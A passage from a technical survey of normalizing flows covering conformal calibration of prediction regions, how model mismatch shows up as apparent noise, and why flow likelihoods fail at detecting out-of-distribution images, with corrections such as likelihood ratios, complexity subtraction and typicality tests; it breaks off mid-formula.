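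Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index*, use such regions to schedule power plants. They enlarge the ball until its image touches conditions under which the system would fail, and the final radius measures how much uncertainty the schedule can tolerate. In a test on two crescent-shaped clouds of points, with $x$ indicating which crescent applied, the squared radii were 3.12 and 2.84. The formula converts these to probabilities of 79% and 76%. When they drew new points from the true distribution, 79% and 75% fell inside the regions.

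Mapping a ball does not generally give the smallest possible region. The ball is in one piece and the map is continuous, so the region is also in one piece. In the example with outcomes near +1 and −1, even a perfect flow maps the central 95% of its base to the interval from −1.16 to 1.16, which includes the empty middle. This interval has length 2.33, compared with 3.94 for the Gaussian network's 95% interval and a total of 0.78 for the two short intervals that together hold 95% of outcomes. When the outcome has two or more dimensions, the part of the region that connects the peaks can be thin and include less empty space. *JAPAN* (English and Lippert, 2025) instead keeps every outcome whose density under the flow exceeds a threshold, so its regions can split into separate pieces.

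### Correcting the coverage

The 95% is the probability that the flow assigns to the region. The share of real outcomes that fall inside, called the coverage, is also 95% only if the flow fits. Suppose a flow for two outcomes has the right shape but makes every spread 20% too small. Real outcomes then land 1.25 times as far from the centre of the base distribution as they should, and the 95% region contains only about 85% of them. Fang, Tan and Huang warn in *CONTRA* (2026) that the error can be large for inputs poorly represented in the training data.

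Their remedy is conformal prediction, a general method that uses held-out data to set the size of prediction regions.

1. Train the conditional flow on one part of the data.
2. Map each of $n$ held-out outcomes to the base distribution and record its distance from the centre.
3. For 90% coverage, sort the distances and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the radius.
4. For a new input, map the ball of that radius to the space of outcomes.

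With 1,200 held-out pairs, the radius is the 1,081st smallest distance. If the new pair comes from the same source as the held-out pairs, its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,201 distances, so it falls inside the ball with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the flow is badly fitted. In the example with spreads 20% too small, the correction for 95% coverage would raise the radius from 2.45 to about 3.06.

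On six real datasets, Fang and colleagues measured coverage between 87% and 91% for a target of 90%. The lowest figure came from a dataset with only 154 held-out pairs. How well the flow fits still affects the size of the region. For predictions of river flow at four sites, the normalizing flow's regions had less than a tenth of the volume of the best rectangular ones. For the drop-off point of a New York taxi given its pick-up point, the flow's regions were about a fifth smaller than the best elliptical ones. With a single outcome, the flow's intervals were slightly longer than those of an established quantile method.

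Conformal coverage is an average over inputs, though. A method that covers 95% of outcomes for the easiest nine-tenths of inputs and 45% for the hardest tenth has an average coverage of 90%. Laplante (2026), in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores*, notes that no method can guarantee useful coverage at every individual input without assumptions about the data. He also shows that the average guarantee holds at each $x$ if the distances from the centre have the same distribution at every $x$. A perfectly fitted flow has this property because it turns every outcome distribution into the same Gaussian. For an imperfect flow, Laplante bounds the coverage error at $x$ by the distance between the predicted and true outcome distributions at $x$, plus the average of that distance over all inputs. Held-out data therefore correct the average coverage,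 but coverage at a particular input still depends on how well the flow fits there.

### When ignorance looks like noise

A conditional flow that matched $p(y \mid x)$ exactly would capture only aleatoric uncertainty, so epistemic uncertainty would have to be estimated separately, for example with an ensemble of conditional flows or an added model as in HybridFlow. Trained flows don't match exactly, and Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* that the mismatch tends to appear as extra spread in the predicted outcomes.

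They study conditional flows trained by flow matching, in which a network learns the direction from noise to outcome. Neural networks tend to learn broad trends before fine detail, so a network that has not finished learning treats nearby inputs as if they were the same. The direction it learns at $x$ is then an average of the correct directions for neighbouring inputs, with more weight on the neighbours most likely to have produced the current point on the path. Sharma and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, following these averaged directions generates a mixture of the neighbours' true outcome distributions. The variance of a mixture has two parts:

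$$\text{learned variance at } x = \text{average noise variance nearby} + \text{variance of the true means nearby}.$$

An ordinary regression network with the same smoothing predicts the average of the nearby means and discards the second part. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, averaged over inputs,

$$\text{learned variance} \;\ge\; \text{true variance} + (\text{error of the learned mean})^2 .$$

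Suppose the true mean follows a sine wave of height 1, which has a mean square of 0.5, and smoothing halves the height of the learned mean, reducing its mean square to 0.125. Mixing neighbours keeps the overall spread at 0.5, so the remaining 0.375 becomes extra variance within the predictions. The learned mean misses half the height of the wave, so its mean squared error is 0.125, and the extra variance is three times that. If smoothing flattens the wave completely, the extra variance and the mean squared error are both 0.5.

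To test the theory, Sharma and colleagues used four known curves with added noise and smoothed the flow in three ways: by stopping training early, by penalizing rapid changes with $x$, and by replacing the network with a kernel method whose smoothness they could set. The learned variance fell steadily as they reduced the smoothing. Across these settings, the extra variance correlated with the squared error of the mean at 0.85 (0.82 by rank), and most points lay near or above the line where the two are equal.

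They also compared the flow with a Gaussian network, dropout, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian neural network on the curve $\sin(10x) + \sin(75x)$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They examined each model at a point in training when the squared error of its mean was between 0.45 and 0.50. Missing the fast wave gives an error of about 0.50, so all five models had learned the slow wave and almost none of the fast one. The other four models centred their predictions on the slow wave, while the flow put much of its probability near the top and bottom of the fast wave, where most of the true outcomes were. The flow's intervals kept roughly the stated coverage throughout training, while those of the other models deviated significantly from it.

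A sine wave spends most of its time near its extremes, so a flow that can't follow a fast wave learns a distribution with two peaks. This is nearly the same shape as in the example where the outcome was +1 or −1 at random. Two peaks can therefore mean that the outcome is random, which no amount of data would change, or that the flow has missed a regular pattern it could learn with more training. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell the two apart from the learned distribution alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the spread to decide whether to collect more data.

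The paper describes the flow's behaviour as apparently unique among the models it tested, but the choice of comparison models limits that claim. A single Gaussian cannot have two peaks, and the others average Gaussians whose means are mostly similar. The five-model comparison left out mixture density networks and flows trained by maximum likelihood, both of which can produce two peaks. Every training step in that comparison used 256 fresh observations, so "epistemic" uncertainty there reflects a lack of training time rather than data. Other experiments in the paper used small fixed datasets, one with only 128 observations, and showed similar extra spread.

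The coverage result carried over to more realistic tasks, including estimating the future reward of simulated robots, predicting how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes, and imitating demonstrations of pushing a block. Coverage on held-out data stayed near or above the stated level until the model began to overfit, and then it dropped. Coverage on the training data stayed high throughout, so the problem can be detected only on held-out data. Before overfitting, conformal correction barely changed the flow's regions. In the robot tasks, the predicted variance also tended to be larger where the squared error was larger. The theorem doesn't guarantee this pattern, because it concerns only averages over inputs. It doesn't guarantee coverage either.

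### Inputs far from the training data

The extra spread comes from nearby training inputs with different outcomes, so it can't be relied on for inputs far from any training data. All the coverage tests by Sharma and colleagues used held-out inputs from the same source as the training data. They show that a flow can widen its predicted spread where it has only partly learned a pattern, but not that it can detect inputs unlike its training data.

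Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the outcomes for inputs near 1 are all within about 0.1 of the same value. At $x = 5$, one flow might continue the narrow peak, while another might spread its probability evenly from −100 to 100. Both can have the same training loss, because the loss evaluates $p(y \mid x)$ only at observed inputs. A smooth network might well continue the narrow peak, giving a confident prediction at $x = 5$ without any nearby data to support it.

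A conditional flow must assign a total probability of one across the possible outcomes for every $x$, even when $x$ is unlike the training data, just as a digit classifier must when given a picture of a shoe. Conformal correction doesn't help, because its guarantee requires the new pair to come from the same source as the held-out pairs. The joint density is $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and training a conditional flow fits only $p(y \mid x)$, not $p(x)$, which describes how common inputs like $x$ were in the training data.

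## Whether low input density means an unfamiliar input

A flow fitted to the inputs alone estimates $p(x)$. In 1994, Bishop suggested using such an estimate to refuse predictions for any input whose density falls below a threshold, because the network has probably seen too few examples nearby.

1. The flow's density is close to the density of the training data.
2. The density of the training data is lower at unfamiliar inputs than at familiar ones.
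3. Therefore, inputs with low density under the flow are unfamiliar, and inputs with high density are familiar.

Both premises sound safe, and many researchers took the conclusion for granted until experiments on images contradicted it in 2018.

### House numbers score higher than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow made of coupling layers, on one image collection and computed densities for another. The collections included CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher density.

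| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (held out) | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| SVHN | SVHN (held out) | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST (held out) | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 1.83 |

The flow trained on photographs assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 2,290 nats per image, since each image has 3,072 values. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so outliers did not cause the gap. Flows trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also assigned higher density to house numbers than to their own training data.

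This result became known as the likelihood paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it in two models that aren't flows, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because images of house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

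Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how well low density identifies unfamiliar images. When flows trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were used to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 0.060 for RealNVP and 0.055 for Glow, so the house number had the higher density in about 94% of pairs of one house number and one photograph. Flagging high densities instead would work for these flows, but it would fail for a RealNVP trained on house numbers, which detected CIFAR-10 photographs by their low density with an AUROC of 0.984. Choosing between the two rules therefore requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

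### Why plain images get high densities

A flow trained on photographs can assign higher density to house numbers partly because house numbers vary less. Suppose the flow models every dimension of the data as an independent standard normal. Its log density for one dimension is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. The $-x^2/2$ term averages −0.5 over the training data, but −0.125 over data with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The log density of the less varied data is therefore higher on average by 0.375 nats per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions, even though the flow was not trained on them.

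Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a variance 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Using a second-order approximation, they showed that these statistics give SVHN a higher average density than CIFAR-10 in any Glow model whose volume change is the same for every input, whatever its weights. The approximation also predicts that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey should raise its density, and it did.

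But variance can't account for the whole gap. In the Gaussian example, the gain is at most 0.5 nats per dimension, even for data that all lie at the centre, while the measured gap between house numbers and photographs was 0.745. When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of Glow's log density, the base-density term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the log-determinant was higher by more than enough to make up for it.

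Kirichenko and colleagues traced the high log-determinant to correlations between neighbouring pixels. A coupling layer's shift in effect predicts half the pixels from the other half, and a small scale raises the density only if that prediction is close. RealNVP's usual checkerboard pattern surrounds each pixel to be predicted with known neighbours, which nearly always have similar colours. A flow trained on photographs learns to copy those colours, and copying is even more accurate on the plain wall around a house number. Suppose the predictions are typically off by 10 grey levels in a photograph and by 2 on the wall. If the network outputs scales of 10 and 2 to match, each predicted pixel on the wall gains $\ln(10/2) = 1.61$ nats over one in the photograph.

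Several of their experiments support this account. In a RealNVP trained on clothing, the layers predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits about as accurately as those of clothing. When they hid the top or bottom half of the image instead of every other pixel, the predictions still became accurate after the first layer, because that layer had encoded information about one half in the other and later layers decoded it. Forcing the prediction network through a narrow bottleneck made both kinds of prediction harder. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing higher densities than digits, as it should, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers slightly higher densities than faces.

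The flows were able to tell the datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained some to raise the density of one dataset and lower that of another, these separated the two cleanly. But this did not generalize to other data, and a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from faces still gave house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10. The researchers also prove that maximum likelihood alone doesn't determine whether unfamiliar images get low density, because the probability left over from fitting the training data can make the density arbitrarily high on any finite set of such images.

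If the problem comes from the similarity between neighbouring pixels, a flow fitted to more abstract features should be better at detecting unfamiliar images. To test this, the researchers passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the 1,792 features it computes for each image. The table compares this flow's AUROC with that of a flow fitted to pixels.

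| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Faces | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | Faces | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimension probably doesn't explain much of the improvement. EfficientNet had already learned from labelled photographs which differences between images matter for naming objects. The flow fitted to its features benefits from that training, while a density fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels does not.

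### What a perfect flow would do

A better flow would not necessarily fix the ranking. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar inputs, $Q$ that of unfamiliar ones and $p_\theta$ the flow's density. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

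The left side is positive if familiar inputs score higher on average. The KL divergence measures how badly the flow fits a distribution and is zero for a perfect fit. $H$ is the entropy, the average negative log density, which is larger for more spread-out data. Even if the flow fits $P$ perfectly, the left side is negative whenever the entropy of $P$ exceeds that of $Q$ by more than $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$.

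The Gaussian example is such a case, and the ranking is wrong even though the flow is exact. Per dimension, the divergence is 0.318 nats and the narrower data have 0.693 nats less entropy, so the difference is 0.318 − 0.693 = −0.375 nats.

The same formula gives a rough breakdown of the result for house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.06 bits per dimension, which can stand in for the entropy of house numbers. The Glow trained on photographs needs only 0.33 bits more, which is roughly the effect of not having trained on house numbers. House numbers also have about 1.41 bits less entropy than photographs, and this reduction is about four times as large as the increase.

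Researchers disagree about whether an exact density of CIFAR-10 photographs would show the paradox. Zhang and colleagues (2021) assumed that the photographs and house numbers do not overlap. House numbers would then have zero density under the true distribution, so the high density the flow gives them must be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere. It does, but with faint noise the density far from every photograph would still be tiny. The CIFAR-10 result therefore probably comes mainly from a badly fitted flow, although the Gaussian example shows that even a good fit does not guarantee that low density identifies unfamiliar inputs.

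In high dimensions, even an exact density can be highest at a point that looks nothing like the data. Under a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log density at a distance $r$ from the centre is $r^2/2$ lower than at the centre. For a random sample, $r^2$ is 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. The log density at the centre is therefore about 500 nats higher than at a typical sample, while nearly all samples have log densities within 70 nats of their average. These samples lie in a thin shell about 31.6 from the centre, and the chance that a sample lands less than half that far out is below $10^{-138}$.

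Most of the probability lies in the typical set, which for single points contains every $x$ with

$$\left| \log p(x) + H \right| \le \epsilon .$$

A typicality test flags inputs outside this set, whether their density is unusually low or high. With $\epsilon = 70$, it would flag the centre of the Gaussian and most of the half-width data, whose log density in 1,000 dimensions is about 375 nats above the typical value.

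The test can't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when their densities are similar, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues add that what counts as typical depends on which quantity is measured. The point $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ has a squared distance of 1,000 from the centre, so a test based on density accepts it. But its coordinates have a mean of 1, while the mean of a random sample's coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.03. A test based on the mean would flag this point and accept the centre.

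### Density depends on the coordinates

A change of coordinates can move the peak of a density, as it did for $x = e^u$. In spherical coordinates, the density of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian gains a factor of $r^{999}$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre. For a fixed direction, the density is then highest at $r = 31.6$ and zero at the centre. Judged by density, the centre would look like the most familiar point in the original coordinates and the least familiar in spherical coordinates, although the distribution and the points are the same.

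Le Lan and Dinh argue that an anomaly is a property of the thing observed, so with unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict should not depend on which equivalent description is used. Density thresholds and typicality tests fail this standard, while classification meets it, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog in any lossless format. Their argument has three steps, each showing more freedom to change the verdict by changing the description.

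- An invertible map can turn nearly any continuous distribution into a uniform one. In one dimension, the map replaces each value with the share of the data below it. The density is then 1 everywhere, so neither test can single out any point.
- An invertible map can produce any ranking. For any continuous positive score that stays above some minimum, there is a map after which the density at each point equals its score. The map has to change only one coordinate: it stretches space wherever the density should fall and squeezes it wherever the density should rise.
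- In two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point and leave the overall distribution exactly as it was.

The last result also applies to the base distribution of a flow. If a map moves points around within the standard Gaussian but leaves the distribution unchanged, composing it with a perfect flow gives another perfect flow. The two flows assign the same density to every input, but one may send a given input close to the centre of the base distribution and the other may send it far away. Distance from the centre is therefore no more reliable than density as a sign of familiarity.

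Ordinary changes of coordinates can greatly alter how the densities of two images compare, even though some coordinates are more meaningful than others and nobody would choose ones designed to reverse the ranking. For example, image files store roughly the square root of brightness. Suppose one image has a brightness of 1% everywhere and another 81%, so the stored values are 0.1 and 0.9. Switching to brightness itself multiplies the density by $1/(2\sqrt{b})$ for each value, where $b$ is the brightness. This raises the dark image's log density relative to the bright one's by $\ln 9 = 2.2$ nats per value, or about 6,750 nats in total, which is three times the gap between house numbers and photographs.

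Li and colleagues give a better version of the reply, arguing that a detector needs a coarse description of the input that keeps the differences that matter and drops the rest. Suppose half of a dataset is dogs from 1,000 breeds and the other half is cats from 10 breeds. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breeds ranks every dog as more unusual than any cat. If the aim is to detect things that are neither, modeling only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better. The improvement on EfficientNet features fits this advice. But the right description depends on what the user means by unfamiliar, and Le Lan and Dinh note that keeping only the relevant variables doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to choose a scale for each variable, and stretching a scale changes the ranking.

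A coordinate system is suitable for ranking inputs by $p(x)$ if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space in those coordinates. Their density is then constant, so ranking by $p(x)$ is the same as ranking by $p(x)$ divided by their density, which is the best possible ranking. Images spread evenly over pixel space look like static, so a threshold on pixel density is suited to detecting static. There is no particular reason to expect it to detect house numbers. Several corrected scores divide $p(x)$ by a second density that describes the expected anomalies. This removes the dependence on coordinates, because changing coordinates changes both densities by the same factor.

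### Better density models that detect worse

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})/p(x)$. A density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues show with a simple example that a better estimate of the denominator can make detection worse. In their example, familiar values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is also a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is adjustable.

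| Mean of the model | Fit to familiar data | AUROC, unfamiliar mean 2 | AUROC, unfamiliar mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | Off by 0.5 nats | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Towards −∞ | Arbitrarily bad | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The exact model treats both unusually low and unusually high values as suspicious, which causes false alarms when all the unfamiliar values are high. Moving the model's mean to the left removes these false alarms. The last column, which extends the original example, shows that if the unfamiliar values are low instead, the shifted model does no better than guessing or gets the order backwards. The best score therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be determined from the training data, so the example is not a reason to prefer bad models.

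The same conflict appeared in real features. Li and colleagues modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. As the fit to ImageNet steadily worsened, detection of photographs from outside its classes steadily improved. A likely reason is that the fitted covariance magnifies small deviations in directions where familiar features hardly vary, and many of those directions are unrelated to whether the object is new.

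The relationship was less clear for flows. Among RealNVPs of various sizes trained on faces, those with the worst likelihoods were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved as the likelihood rose, then declined for the best-fitting models. Likelihood on held-out data is therefore a weak guide to detection, though a very low value still suggests that a model will detect poorly.

Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as a stand-in for the log density. This measure did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from another collection but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model often removed it accurately, even though it had never trained on such images. This resembles the result for coupling layers, where what the layers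 learned from one kind of image worked just as well on another.

### Why tabular data mostly escape

Nearly all of this evidence concerns images. Many practical uses of anomaly detection involve tables, with a row for each patient or transaction and a column for each measurement. Kirichenko and colleagues tested flows on two tables from particle physics, training on one class of event and treating the other as unfamiliar. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.88, and the familiar class always scored higher on average.

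Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a much larger test on all 47 tables in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the rest plus the anomalies. A plain density threshold with a flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, the best of 14 methods, and the runner-up had 0.836. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one table, a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other 13 methods also fell below 0.5 there. The typicality test did worse than the plain threshold overall. Kim, Phee and Yoon chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same tables, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic, but this should not affect the comparison much.

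The headline claim that the paradox occurred on none of the tables depends on a definition that is lenient toward the flow. A table counts only if most of the other methods beat the flow and every one of those wins exceeds a set margin, which was at least 0.3 in the main analysis, so a single narrow win rules the table out. It is reasonable to try to separate a failure of the flow from a dataset that is hard for every method, but the count of one inverted ranking in 47 is easier to interpret. No other method beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any table.

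Kim and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference from images. One is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the possible size of a reversed gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to fewer components and fitted a RealNVP. With CIFAR-100 (photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in more categories) as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. When they swapped the datasets, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Reducing the dimension therefore weakened the effect in both directions but never corrected a wrong ranking.

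Low dimension can't fully explain why the paradox rarely appears in tables, because the half-width Gaussian already has an AUROC of 0.30 in one dimension and 0.02 in ten. If anomalies in tables were usually packed more tightly than normal rows, the paradox would also appear in a table with ten columns. Since it rarely does, most of the anomalies probably have extreme values or odd combinations of values, which a density threshold detects well.

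The other proposed reason is that columns in a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels, which leaves a flow fewer generic regularities to exploit on unfamiliar data. Kim and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the data vary in and divided this by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio was at most 2% for four image collections and between 39% and 81% for four example tables. Their choice of flow, NICE, may also have helped. NICE is an early design whose volume change is the same for every input, so it can't raise the density of plain inputs by adjusting its scale. It also detected anomalies better than RealNVP.

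The paradox is therefore mainly a problem for densities of raw images, especially when the training images are varied and the unfamiliar ones are plain. Tables with very many strongly related columns, such as genetic measurements, may behave more like images than typical tables do. Using learned features usually gives unfamiliar inputs lower density than familiar ones, but it doesn't guarantee useful detection. The flow beat the other neural methods on nine of ten sets of image and text features. Its AUROC was 0.95 on features of CIFAR-10, but only 0.58 on features of house numbers and 0.50 on film reviews, where the other methods also did little better than guessing.

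## Corrections to the likelihood score

A flow trained on photographs assigns higher density to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, but its densities still contain some information about the training data. Since 2019, researchers have tried to recover that information by correcting the density. Each correction depends on what its inventors think is wrong with raw likelihood, and therefore on which differences between inputs they think matter.

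### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. They treat an image of a shirt as two independent parts: the black pixels around the shirt, and the content that makes it a shirt. To isolate the content, they train a second model on copies of the training data in which they have randomly changed some of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The changes destroy the content but roughly preserve general statistics such as the share of black pixels. The score is

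$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. If both fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels. A low score means an unfamiliar input.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, each black or one of 16 shades of grey. A model of clothing gives black a probability of 1/2, each of four shades common in clothing 1/10, and each of the other twelve 1/120. An idealized background model also gives black 1/2 but gives each of the 16 shades 1/32.

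| Image | Clothing model (log₂) | Background model (log₂) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt: 3 black pixels, 7 in clothing shades | −26.3 | −38.0 | 11.7 |
| Digit: 9 black pixels, 1 in another shade | −15.9 | −14.0 | −1.9 |

The clothing model assigns the digit about 1,300 times the probability it assigns the shirt. The difference ranks the shirt above the digit because black pixels add nothing to it. But a thin strap, with nine black pixels and one in a clothing shade, scores only 1.7. Any unfamiliar object in clothing shades also scores as well as a shirt.

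Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model rather than a flow. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. In a task much closer to a practical one, they trained a sequence model on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists discovered after 2016. In DNA, the "background" is the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. The AUROC rose less than it did for images, from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers.

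The ratio assumes that whatever survives the random changes is irrelevant. It also requires choosing how many values to change, which Ren and colleagues did using a different set of unfamiliar data. Kim and Yoon fixed the rate at 20% and applied the ratio to two flows, Glow and ResFlow (which builds invertible layers from residual networks). When the unfamiliar images were more complex than the training images, the ratio could ruin a score that already worked. With ResFlow trained on digits and tested on clothing, the AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.087. Glow handled that pair well, but with Glow trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.108.

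### Subtracting complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an ordinary file compressor as the background model. If $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per value, and $d$ the number of values, their score is

$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

and a high score means an unfamiliar input. A compressor that spends $n$ bits on an image in effect gives it a probability of $2^{-n}$, so this is also a likelihood ratio. It needs no second model and no tuning.

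For models trained on CIFAR-10, log-likelihood and compressed image size had correlations of −0.90 or stronger, which motivated the correction. In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler.

With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the correction raised the AUROC between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. Even 0.736 overstates how well the score separates the two datasets, because the test used the CIFAR-10 images Glow had trained on. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs reached an AUROC of 0.618 against those training images, so the score partly reflects whether Glow had already seen an image.

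Correcting likelihood by compressed size assumes that this size captures the irrelevant differences, and the result can depend on the choice of compressor. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models, but many kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

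Faces are a harder test for the correction. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (*The Signal in the Noise*, 2026) applied the PNG version to a continuous flow trained on faces. The AUROC fell from an already poor 0.179 to 0.077 for house numbers, and from 0.728 to 0.224 for photographs. Kim and Yoon, who also used PNG, got 0.800 and 0.974 with their two flows for faces against house numbers. Neither paper explains the difference, so it is hard to predict whether the correction will help a new flow.

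### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, keep the density unchanged but flag an input if its density is unusually high or low. For a single input, the score is $|\log p(x) + H|$, with the entropy $H$ estimated from the training data. At separating photographs from house numbers, the score had an AUROC of 0.790 with the flow of Bomatter and colleagues and 0.887 with ResFlow, but only 0.493 with Kim and Yoon's Glow.

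The typicality test assumes that unfamiliar inputs have unusual densities, so it fails when their densities cluster near the familiar average. Suppose the log densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both follow bell curves with the same centre, but the unfamiliar curve is half as wide. Unfamiliar inputs then look more typical than familiar ones, and the AUROC is 0.30. Something similar happened when ResFlow was trained on photographs and tested on faces, where the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.363, compared with 0.635 for the raw density.

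### Thin regions of high density

In 2024, Kamkari and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of the paradox. An unfamiliar image may lie in a region that has high density but is too thin to hold much probability. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the other 0.1% over a nearby sheet with an area of 1 and a thickness of one millionth. The density is about 1 in the cube and 1,000 in the sheet, yet only one sample in a thousand lands in the sheet.

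Local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a point can move while staying plausible under the model. It is 3 in a solid cube and about 2 in a thin sheet. The method pairs this number with the density and flags points where the density is high but the dimension is low. It estimates the dimension from the flow's Jacobian, counting only the directions that the map from base to data doesn't shrink almost to zero. Bomatter and colleagues point out that this requires the whole Jacobian matrix, which is practical for Glow but takes too much computation for large flow-matching models.

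The correction assumes that familiar data vary in many directions wherever they are common. If the sheet held half of the probability instead of 0.1%, its dimension would still be about 2, and the rule would flag half of all familiar inputs. Photographs of airplanes against a plain sky might be a milder case. Neither of the 2026 papers compares this method with its own, so their relative performance is unknown.

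### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon start from entropy. By the formula they take from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, familiar inputs can have a lower average log density than unfamiliar ones if the unfamiliar ones have much less entropy. Adding random noise to the unfamiliar inputs raises their entropy. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $Q'$ is the distribution of the noisy inputs, Kim and Yoon prove that

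$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \ge \tfrac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

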